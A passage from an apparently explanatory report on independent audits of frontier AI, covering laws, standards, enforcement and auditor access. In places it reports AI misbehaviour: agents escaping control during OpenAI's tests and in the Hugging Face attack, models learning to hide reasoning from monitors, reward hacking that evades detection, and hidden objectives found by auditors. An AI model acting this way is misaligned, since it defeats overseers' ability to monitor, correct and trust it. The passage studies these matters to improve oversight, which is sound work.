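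Repeated attempts can mislead an auditor even more. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1 per cent has about a 5 per cent chance of getting through a batch of 300 tests without a failure. If the developer runs 20 batches without telling the auditor, the chance that at least one has no failures is about 63 per cent, and the developer could show the auditor only that one.

### The standards an auditor can use now

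An auditor of a frontier developer can choose among several written standards, which can be used to check different things. The developer's own safety framework is usually the most specific about the dangers of its models. An audit against it shows whether the developer did what it promised.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to identify serious risks, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, and test their models against that limit. The code sets out this procedure in detail but mostly lets each company choose the limit. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Meta declined, so an auditor could hold it to the Act but not to the code.

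ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. Certification bodies check, for example, whether the organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. The standard sets no limit on how often a model may fail. A company whose chatbot refuses 99.9 per cent of dangerous requests and a company whose chatbot refuses 80 per cent could both hold the certificate if each follows an orderly process for setting and reviewing its own targets.

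State law gives some of these documents legal force. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Illinois will require large developers to publish a framework covering risk thresholds, safeguards, release decisions, protection of model weights and incident response. The company still writes most of the framework's content, and a yearly audit checks whether the company complies with it.

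### When the audited company wrote the standard

An audit against a company's own framework can't show that the framework is good enough. If a developer promises to stop a release when more than 20 per cent of dangerous requests succeed, and the auditor measures 15 per cent, the developer passes. A competitor with a limit of 1 per cent and a measured rate of 2 per cent fails, although its chatbot is safer. Such audits can therefore reward developers for promising less, and a customer who sees only "pass" and "fail" would choose the less safe chatbot.

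A company can also rewrite its standard. Illinois requires developers to publish material updates within 30 days, so readers can see the change. But if a company weakens a promise in June, an audit in December may find full compliance with the weaker version.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, objected to this arrangement in a letter to the Senate that Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other organisations also signed. They asked Congress to let the government, instead of the companies, set binding safety standards, and to make independent audits mandatory. Brundage and colleagues propose a less sweeping remedy, in which auditors would choose their own measures and criteria as well as checking the company's.

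Company-written standards have some advantages. Developers know their systems best, and they can revise a framework faster than a legislature can amend a law. A clear promise also leaves less to an auditor's opinion. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that Illinois would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Precise standards remedy subjectivity, but a government can write them too once experts know what to require. Until then, legal minimums for each framework would at least prevent the emptiest promises.

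### Who must undergo an audit, and from when

As of early December 2026, no American law requires frontier developers to have a yearly outside audit. Illinois will be the first state to require one, in 2028. Several other measures create a supply of auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. In these measures, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is a body that a public authority designates or licenses to assess AI systems.

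| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who must undergo an audit | Auditor and timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | A competent and financially independent auditor, every year from 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | State agency designates IVOs, which need the designation by 2028 |
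| California AB 1405 | Law since September 2026 | Nobody | AI auditors must register with the state by 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | Nobody; companies may volunteer | Up to five IVOs in a state pilot |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 | No yearly duty; accounts differ on a single audit | See below |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Commission has been able to fine developers since 2 August 2026 | No general yearly audit; signatories of the code accept outside testing of the most capable models, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators |
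| Federal FRONTIER Act | Bill of July 2026, under revision | Large and very large developers | Yearly auditor, plus a federally licensed IVO for the very large |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed September 2026 | Six companies, by their own promise | An external auditor or evaluator |

Kalkar and colleagues, who compiled most of the American measures in October 2026, also list a Virginia law that commissions a study of IVOs and an Ohio bill for voluntary licences. Their table does not include New York, and Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) treats Illinois's audit requirement as the first for large developers. WTOP News, however, reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer becomes large enough for the law to cover it. The table and the legal summary agree, so the single audit is doubtful, and no account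 suggests that New York requires annual audits.

In Europe, a developer that has signed the code does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it searched for qualified evaluators and found none. There are so few evaluators that a developer could truthfully claim the second exception. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf.

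The federal bill has the most ambitious design. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), large developers, which have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million, would undergo a yearly compliance audit. Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and revenue above $5 billion, would also retain an IVO to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The summary calls this assessment ongoing, while Kalkar and colleagues describe it as twice-yearly.

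The second check avoids the weakness of a self-written standard because the IVO must ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. But experts have no agreed way to answer that question. One expert might put the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 100,000, and the auditor's choice between these estimates could decide the result.

Congress is unlikely to pass the bill in its original form. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action since the bill's referral to two House committees in July. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the bill and may proceed without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed must start again.

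The federal bill could strengthen or weaken Illinois's audits, depending on how it treats state laws. The July version would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas including third-party auditing, and the summary names Illinois's law as a target. If enacted, that version could have ended the state's audits before the first one took place. In November, Trahan proposed letting stricter state laws stand, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

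The proposals also differ in when audits happen. A yearly audit might come eleven months after a company releases a dangerous model. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of October 2026 would require independent audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. That would give auditors much more influence over the outcome, but a late audit would also delay the product.

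Some developers support audit laws. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill, and Anthropic sent representatives to its signing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* also reports that a senior OpenAI executive supports mandatory outside reviews. An audit law is easier for a company to support when it holds the company mainly to a framework that the company wrote itself.

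### From a finding to a consequence

Fines are the most direct way to enforce a standard. In Illinois, the full audit report will go to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General, who alone can bring a civil case. The proposed federal law would send redacted audit reports to the US Attorney General and to those of participating states, and a violation could cost a company up to $1 million a day. But before a company is fined, a prosecutor must decide that the audit's finding amounts to a breach and prove it.

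The federal bill would be quicker in an emergency. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could restrict or suspend the model. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge the order at a hearing. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes the IVO model, welcomed the bill but asked for ways to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. For example, if an IVO found that a filter missed a third of dangerous requests but saw no imminent attack, it could report poor safeguards, but the emergency power would not apply.

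In a liability case, someone harmed by an AI system could use an unfavourable audit as evidence that the company knew of the danger and did nothing. A favourable audit could help the company defend itself. Connecticut's pilot allows verified companies to use their verification as supporting evidence in civil cases, which gives them a reason to volunteer. The benefit to the public depends on how hard the verification is to pass, since an easy audit would protect careless companies. A federal draft of June 2026 would have shielded IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, so victims could not have sued an auditor for carelessness.

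A hospital or government agency can refuse to buy a chatbot that lacks a satisfactory audit, without having to prove that the company broke the law. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, especially for health and defence. Refusing to buy works best when the buyer is large and has other suppliers to choose from. It has less effect on a system that the developer uses only internally, because no one is buying it.

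Insurers can use audit findings to set premiums. If an insurer expects a 2 per cent yearly chance of a $100 million claim, it must charge at least $2 million a year. If an audit convinces it that the chance is 1 per cent, the premium can fall by $1 million, which gives the company a reason to pay for the audit. But insurers need to know whether their policies cover harm from AI, and Brundage and colleagues ask governments to settle this quickly. Insurance also gives little incentive to prevent losses beyond the policy's limit. A developer with $200 million of cover pays no extra premium for the chance that a disaster will cost $10 billion.

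ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked its agreements with outside assessors to its promises under the White House Accord. No clause of the accord would punish a company for breaking such a promise, so the only direct sanction is bad publicity, which could embarrass the company and lose it customers. The company might also face a claim under general consumer law if its public statements had misled people, and California is now testing such a claim.

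### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it harms or endangers a whole community. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Bonta's office as calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment.

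Press accounts trace the case to the incident, OpenAI's own disclosures and a subpoena that the state served in October, and don't mention an audit as its starting point. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents during tests more than 80 times. Outside evaluators investigated the July attack, but only after it happened. Enforcement therefore began without a compliance audit in this case, but that doesn't show that audits are unnecessary, because an audit of OpenAI's testing environment in the spring might have found the weakness before the agents used it.

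The state wants a court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, take away profits from any misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person OpenAI misled. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order to change its practices could matter more than either sum.

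OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He added that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. No court has yet ruled on the claims. Because the state used OpenAI's disclosures in its suit, companies may become less candid in their voluntary reports. A legal duty to report and undergo audits would reduce that problem, because companies would also face a penalty for failing to report.

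### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City has required audits of a narrower kind of AI since 2023. Its Local Law 144 covers software that scores or ranks job applicants and plays a large part in hiring decisions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer who publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.40, has met this requirement. A low ratio may still help an applicant who sues under other discrimination laws.

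In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) studied how employers responded. A team of 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, as a job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or fewer than 5 per cent, and notices to applicants from 13. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their tool plays a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An employer that decides the law doesn't apply has nothing to publish. Some employers may also have withheld audits with poor results.

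The New York State Comptroller's office reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors examined the same 32 companies and found at least 17 possible cases. The city's telephone helpline misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about the law, which may partly explain why there were so few complaints.

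An employer could owe more than $500,000 for a year of unlawful use, because each day counts as a separate violation, with a fine of up to $500 for the first and up to $1,500 for each later one. The fines were still a weak deterrent because the city rarely looked for violations and applicants rarely knew about them. Frontier AI laws avoid part of this problem by using thresholds for computing power and revenue to define who must comply, which leaves a company less room to exempt itself. A regulator can also notice a missing report more easily because it has only a handful of developers to watch.

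### Platform audits in the European Union

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is a closer precedent because it requires yearly audits of very large and secretive technology companies, those running online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The companies pay for the audits. Auditors check whether a company has met its duties under the act, including those to assess and reduce risks to the public, and give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

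If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditors must recommend improvements. The platform has one month to report how it will carry them out, or to explain why it rejects a recommendation and what it will do instead. The Commission receives the reports and can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover. Platforms must also publish the audit reports, with confidential material removed, so researchers and journalists can compare them. Audit findings are therefore more clearly tied to consequences than under New York City's law.

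The first audit reports appeared in late 2024. In December 2025 the Commission imposed its first fine under the act, €120 million on the social network X, for misleading users with its blue verification marks, keeping an inadequate record of advertisements and denying researchers access to data. As in California, the public authority opened the investigation itself. It did so in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports, so an audit can't have started the case, though one could have added evidence later.

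Some duties are also harder to audit than others. An auditor can check whether a platform publishes a record of its advertisements by searching it for a sample of known ones. It is much harder to judge whether the platform has taken "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to public debate, because the act doesn't specify how much reduction in risk is enough. Auditors have had to rely partly on benchmarks that the platforms supplied, and two competent auditors could examine the same safeguards and reach different opinions.

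## How audits help to develop standards where none are settled

Europe's platform auditors had to give an opinion even where the law did not specify how far risks had to be reduced. Auditors of frontier AI can avoid this problem by reporting what they measured, how they measured it and what they could not establish, and leaving others to decide whether the result is acceptable. If several auditors measure the same thing in the same way, their reports also give legislators or standards bodies some evidence to base a requirement on.

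### Audits without a pass mark

Even if nobody has set a limit on how often the chatbot in the weapons example may fail, an auditor can measure how often the version on sale gives a usable answer when asked for help growing a dangerous germ. If it does so for 12 of 300 requests, the auditor would report a failure rate of 4 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 7 per cent. The auditor would also describe the requests and the safeguards in place, but would not judge whether the rate is acceptable. A hospital that wants a rate below 1 per cent could then reject the chatbot, and a legislator could consider whether 4 per cent should be legal.

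Manheim and colleagues compare AI audits to financial audits. If auditors find that a company's debts exceed its assets, the company may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit. Similarly, an AI auditor can establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted books and what it did to exclude them. Regulators and the public can then argue about what the rule should be.

Where there is no agreed limit for a risk, an auditor can also test whether the evidence supports a company's own conclusion. In 2025 Anthropic argued that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, a risk with no agreed limit. By this it meant that the models were very unlikely to act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. In METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers graded each problem by its effect on Anthropic's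 conclusion, and called a problem critical only if it made them significantly disagree. They found no critical problems and agreed that the risk was low, although they thought Anthropic was overconfident that it would notice hidden bad intentions. This method leaves some vagueness, because two reviewers could agree that a risk is "very low" while having different levels of risk in mind.

### What published evaluations leave out

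Readers who must judge for themselves need to know how the auditors worked. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information) on nine items, and the average was 0.86. Scores were higher for what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15) than for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) or the integrity of the process (0.15), which covers how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

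Only seven of the 20 reports specified the evaluators' resources, such as computing power, time or level of access to the model. Twelve mentioned the evaluators' expertise, but only three mentioned their background. None stated what change to the system would make the report's results obsolete, so a reader could not tell whether a result still applied after an update.

The seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and government institutes) scored about 1.0 on average, only slightly higher than the average of about 0.8 for the thirteen from developers. All seven outside reports scored zero on integrity, even though readers rely on outside evaluators to be disinterested. The scores measure only what the reports disclosed, so a low score doesn't mean that the evaluation was poor.

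Government and company rules did little to fill these gaps. Of 21 governance frameworks that Staufer and colleagues examined, 8 called for disclosure about integrity and 2 about access and resources. They propose an audit card, a standard checklist that evaluators would complete for each report. Completing it would take time that small evaluators may not have, and it can't prevent false answers. But it would let readers see at once if an evaluator had, for example, only three days with the model.

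Some of this has since become part of the audit standard AEF-1, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators must also disclose any financial dependence on the company.

### From a single review to a written rule

A practice can become a standard gradually, as auditors reuse a method that worked, customers ask for it in contracts, and regulators eventually require it. Manheim and colleagues describe the later stages for ISO standards. These have no legal force of their own, but they often appear in contracts, and regulators may then adopt them. The review of Anthropic's sabotage report is an example of the early stage.

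Some of the method came from METR's earlier evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, for which METR asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist" of the assumptions on which the evaluation depended. METR used a similar checklist for Anthropic, in which it asked the company to confirm, among other things, that it had not trained the model to hide a dangerous ability.

On 20 August 2025 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of its report, along with the passages it planned to redact. It asked the team to comment on four aspects of the redactions:

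- their general nature and scope;
- whether Anthropic's stated reasons for them were sound;
- whether they struck a fair balance between the company's interests and the public's;
- whether they hid anything that mattered to METR's disagreements with the report.

METR's questions led Anthropic to correct parts of its report. Anthropic had first answered that its training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure can teach a model to leave out suspicious reasoning, which would make monitoring less reliable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the version published on 28 October listed 3 significant and 9 minor ones.

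Anthropic planned the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy, according to *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Those obligations came four months later, on 24 February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) added a section on external review. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request reviews and approve the reviewers.

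Under version 3.4, from July 2026, reviewers must address the adequacy of the information, the rigour of the analysis, any disagreements, and ways to reduce the risk. METR's earlier review covered the same four topics and used the same four questions about redactions. A full review is compulsory only if a model could automate AI research to a specified degree and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging the company's conclusions. Anthropic will ask reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days, whereas METR's pilot took ten weeks, including several rounds of revision.

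Anthropic supplied the redaction questions, so METR did not discover them through trial and error. The pilot showed that an outside reviewer could answer them publicly without revealing secrets, and that the process could expose mistakes. So far this is only one company's rule, and other developers and reviewers would have to adopt it for it to become a common standard. Anthropic calls external review an experiment, and its chief executive and a designated officer still decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy is also closer to an audit standard than to an AI standard, because it specifies what reviewers should examine but sets no limit on the risk they may find.

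### The case for an audit standards board

Manheim and colleagues argue that the field needs a permanent board to write and revise the rules for audits. Their argument has five main premises:

1. Fixed standards go out of date.
2. Standards written by the industry lack credibility.
3. Government rules adapt slowly, and companies treat their limits as targets.
4. An audit should disclose facts, not create requirements.
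5. It must nevertheless be possible to fail an audit.

There is good evidence that fixed standards go out of date. In less than a year, ChatGPT changed its underlying model and gained the ability to work with images. In early 2023, AutoGPT, a program that linked several copies of a language model, let text-only models pursue multi-step plans. The paper points out that no earlier internal audit had tested for this. Published tests can also lose their value. OpenAI had access to many of the questions and answers in FrontierMath, a mathematics test, and others learned of this only later. But these examples concern tests of what a model can do, whereas a rule that auditors must disclose who pays them would have been as useful in 2022 as it is now.

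The claim about credibility rests mainly on analogy. People would not trust a company that set its own accounting standards, and industry-led audits in chocolate production and mining often protected reputations more than they corrected abuses. Developers could still write a good standard, but outsiders would have little reason to believe it was good.

The paper warns that any numerical limit in government rules creates pressure on developers to get as close to it as possible. For example, a developer whose chatbot fails 0.2 per cent of the time might loosen an expensive filter if the law allowed 1 per cent. This is a reason to choose limits carefully, but it applies equally to limits set by a board.

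Together, the first three premises support a body that keeps revising standards and that the industry doesn't control, but they don't show that it must be independent of government. The paper's own models of flexible guidance include letters from a government regulator, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, explaining how its rules apply to new cases. The paper also leaves important questions open, including who would fund the board and whether it would accredit auditors. It acknowledges that a board would not by itself prevent companies from gaining control of regulation.

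### Can a company fail an audit that sets no requirements?

The last two premises are compatible if a company can fail in ways other than falling short of a requirement, which is what failure normally means. Manheim and colleagues give the example of a company that misleads its auditors. In the weapons example, a developer that reports one clean batch of tests and conceals 19 bad ones has failed in this way, whatever failure rate the law permits. A company can also fail to meet its own claims, for instance if it advertises a failure rate below 1 per cent and the auditor measures 4 per cent.

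The paper also recommends that auditors report faults that the company has since fixed. If the chatbot's rate falls from 4 per cent to 0.3 per cent after the auditor points out a weakness, the report should give both figures, because the first shows how well the company's own checks work. METR partly followed this practice with Anthropic. It published the number of issues in its earlier draft and described some of the corrections, but did not list every issue that Anthropic had resolved.

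The paper also proposes that standards groups define tests that models must pass, and that development or release should stop if they don't. Such tests would be strict requirements, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that audits shouldn't create requirements. The paper leaves requirements to regulators and lawmakers, "not those who design or carry out audits", but a group that wrote audit standards would be designing audits.

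American accounting avoids the problem by giving the two tasks to separate bodies. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes the rules that company accounts must follow. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes and enforces the rules for auditors of listed companies. Manheim and colleagues use the FASB as a model for their board, but a board that wrote only audit standards would be closer to the PCAOB. If AI auditing were divided the same way, the board could decide how auditors measure a chatbot's failure rate, and a public authority could decide what rate should stop a release.

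### Other ways to set the rules

Developers have begun to compile their own practices. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, published a report on how its members use third-party assessments. The report describes three kinds of assessment. In confirmation assessments, outsiders check the developer's own work, for example by repeating its tests. In robustness assessments, they apply different methods or attack the safeguards. In supplementation assessments, they provide skills or staff that the developer lacks.

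These distinctions help to show what conclusions a result can support. A biologist who helps a developer write tests has supplemented its work but has not independently confirmed that the model is safe. The report also describes practical problems, such as tests whose results change with small differences in wording. The Frontier Model Forum presents these practices as emerging, not as a standard, and leaves the accreditation of assessors to future work. It acknowledges that without technical standards, results from different assessors are hard to compare. Throughout the report, the developer decides when an outside assessment is appropriate and how deep it should go.

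Company practice can still become part of formal standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has outlined a standard for testing AI systems and intends to hand it over to the international standards process. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) recommended an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI and pointed to the group's own reports as a record of current practice. If the drafters rely heavily on those reports, developers will have influenced the standard without formally controlling it.

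The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, produced the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) to guide third-party evaluators. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a member of the network, expects the document to make evaluations easier to compare. It has more public backing than a trade group's report, but it doesn't give anyone the power to discipline a careless auditor.

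Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Governments would approve its standards. It could inspect audits, impose fines and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To check an audit, it could give a second auditor the same access and compare their conclusions. Several governments could appoint members of its board, and many of the members would come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

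The same paper proposes accreditation at several levels. Every accredited auditor would need to understand AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could gain further qualifications in areas such as biosecurity. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work, which would let academics contribute. Accreditation would replace the informal judgements the field now relies on. Experts told Staufer and colleagues that they mostly assess evaluators by their reputation and previous work.

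ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, already sets formal requirements for bodies that certify companies against the AI management standard, ISO/IEC 42001. These include requirements for the competence of their auditors. A national accreditation body can use the standard to decide whether a certifier is fit to issue certificates. But a certifier could meet it without being able to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, so it covers only part of what a frontier AI overseer would need.

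Lawmakers could instead license several independent verification organisations and let them compete. The government would set the aim, such as keeping the risk of catastrophic misuse low, and each verifier would develop its own methods. Competition might produce better tests sooner than a single board could, but it could also reward leniency. If three verifiers accept failure rates of up to 1, 2 and 5 per cent, a developer with a rate of 3 per cent will hire the last one. The licensing authority could discourage this by occasionally having several verifiers examine the same system and investigating large differences in their results.

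| Arrangement | Who writes the rules | Who checks the auditors | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' shared practice | Developers | The developers that hire them | Outsiders have little reason to trust it |
| Guidance from government institutes | Public experts | Nobody | Evaluators can ignore it |
| Audit standards board | Companies, auditors, regulators and the public | Possibly the board | Its powers and funding are undecided |
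| Overseer modelled on the PCAOB | An independent body, with government approval | The same body | It probably needs new laws |
| Competing licensed verifiers | Each verifier, within public aims | The licensing authority | Developers may choose the most lenient |

These arrangements could also be introduced one after another. Brundage and colleagues expect that it will take time to establish an overseer with legal powers, and recommend that in the meantime companies, insurers and philanthropists pay for public reports on the quality of audits. These reports could include how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, which would show whether the field is ready for stricter standards.

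### Objections and replies

If auditors write the rules they apply, they may favour rules that suit them. AEF-1, for example, came from evaluation organisations. Its guideline of 20 business days may be sound, but it also protects established evaluators from cheaper and faster competitors. Yet excluding auditors from the drafting would lose their practical knowledge. The PCAOB dealt with a similar problem by adopting the accounting profession's existing standards as interim rules in 2003 and then replacing them. Some lasted about two decades, so an AI overseer that did the same should set expiry dates.

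A standard could also lock in poor methods before anyone knows which ones are good. NIST kept detailed testing instructions out of its outline because the methods are changing so quickly, and Anthropic says it can't yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a danger threshold. These are good reasons to delay numerical limits on risk but weak reasons to delay reporting rules, because an evaluator can already disclose its funding, its access and how much time it had for testing. Standards bodies could settle the reporting rules first and add numerical limits as evidence accumulates.

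Developers may train their systems to meet a criterion without making them safer. METR raised a version of this concern about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had trained the model against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by cheating at the task, but it could penalise only the cases it caught. The model might have learned to cheat less, or to cheat in ways that were harder to detect. METR was not convinced by Anthropic's evidence that the cheating had not become harder to detect, although it thought the model's limited abilities made serious harm unlikely.

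Secret tests reduce this problem. Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to train on an auditor's test material, and auditors to plant canaries in it, which are unique strings of characters. A model that can reproduce a canary was probably trained on the material. METR placed one at the end of its review of Anthropic's report. Canaries can reveal training on leaked tests, but not training on similar questions that the developer wrote itself. Auditors therefore also need methods that the developer hasn't seen, such as the robustness assessments that the Frontier Model Forum describes.

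Finally, a small group of specialists could end up deciding questions that the public should decide. Experts can estimate how often a chatbot helps would-be attackers, but their expertise doesn't qualify them to decide how much of that risk other people should bear in return for a better chemistry tutor. Having elected governments set the limit partly answers this objection. Auditors would still influence the outcome by choosing what to measure, since legislators are unlikely to limit a harm that no audit reports. Manheim and colleagues observe that people harmed by algorithms rarely help write standards.

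## What access auditors need and how far their findings can be trusted

Auditors can measure only what a company lets them access. In the weapons example, an auditor with an ordinary customer account can count how often the chatbot refuses. But however many requests they send, they can't determine whether someone who stole a copy of the model could train it to stop refusing.

### Kinds of access

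With black-box access, auditors see only what goes into a system and what comes out. With grey-box access, they also see some internal quantities, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, so auditors can read its weights and activations (the numbers it computes while processing a request) and fine-tune it (train it further). *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the company built and uses the system. Brundage and colleagues would also let auditors interview staff and read records of decisions.

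| What the auditor gets | A claim it can support in the weapons example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the version on sale | The chatbot refuses a stated share of one type of request | Whether the refusals come from the model or from a filter |
| Queries with the filter switched off | The model itself refuses if the filter fails | Whether someone could train the refusals away |
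| Weights, activations and fine-tuning | A thief who retrained a stolen copy would get little useful help | Whether anyone could steal the weights |
| Training data | The developer removed papers on growing dangerous germs | Whether the model can work out the same facts from other material |
| Documents | The safety committee saw the final results before the release | Whether staff follow the written procedure |
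| Logs | Staff reviewed the filter's alerts within a day | Activity that no system recorded |
| Interviews with staff | The procedure works in practice as the company describes it | What staff don't know or won't tell |

Auditors need time and computing power to use the other kinds of access, though neither supports a claim by itself. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model but has one afternoon and no suitable computer can't test the claim about the thief. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026), the audit standard AEF-1 therefore calls for enough computing power to repeat and vary tests, as well as enough time and control over the methods.

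Adan and colleagues describe a case in which evaluators contributed to a test but had little access. In 2025 Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Its researchers wrote tasks about fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document records that the Kenyan team ran a model. Evaluators in that position can vouch only for the test material, not for the results.

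### The dispute over black-box access

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, companies that invited outside auditors mostly gave them black-box access, and many proposals for audits didn't mention access at all. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box audits are too weak. Auditors can try only a tiny fraction of a chatbot's possible inputs and have to guess which ones matter. They can't examine a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that learns the test questions can also correct the chatbot's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

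White-box access gives auditors better tools. A black-box tester looking for a request that defeats the chatbot's refusals tries one wording after another. A tester with access to gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would change the output, can have a program search for such a request. Fine-tuning can reveal abilities the model doesn't normally display. Training records can help auditors trace a fault to the data that caused it.

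*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum and stresses that it works the same way for any kind of model, carries fewer risks than deeper access, and lets auditors measure how the system behaves in practice. This is compatible with the position of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary but still insufficient for some audits. But black-box results reflect ordinary behaviour only if auditors and customers get the same system and it behaves the same way for both.

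Casper and colleagues reviewed techniques but did not measure how much an audit improves when auditors get more access. An experiment published by other researchers in 2025 gives some idea. The researchers trained a hidden objective into a model and had several teams look for it. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not.

### What more access, data and computing power buy

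Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access alongside two other resources. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that they trained to perform one audit task. They varied three things:

- access, from the model's final answer alone, through its output probabilities or raw score, to its hidden layers (the successive stages of computation inside it), starting with the one nearest the output;
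- data, meaning the number of queries or transcripts available to the probe;
- computing power, meaning the size of the probe.

For every combination of the three, they trained a probe and tested it on cases it had not seen. They repeated this 64 times per combination, because chance affects how well a probe learns. For lie detection alone, they tested 280 combinations for each language model. If two combinations give equally good audits, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

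The first task was to estimate unfairness in 1,650 small classifiers, programs that give a yes-or-no answer. The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average prediction for two groups:

$$\Delta = \left|\,\text{average prediction for group 1} - \text{average prediction for group 0}\,\right|$$

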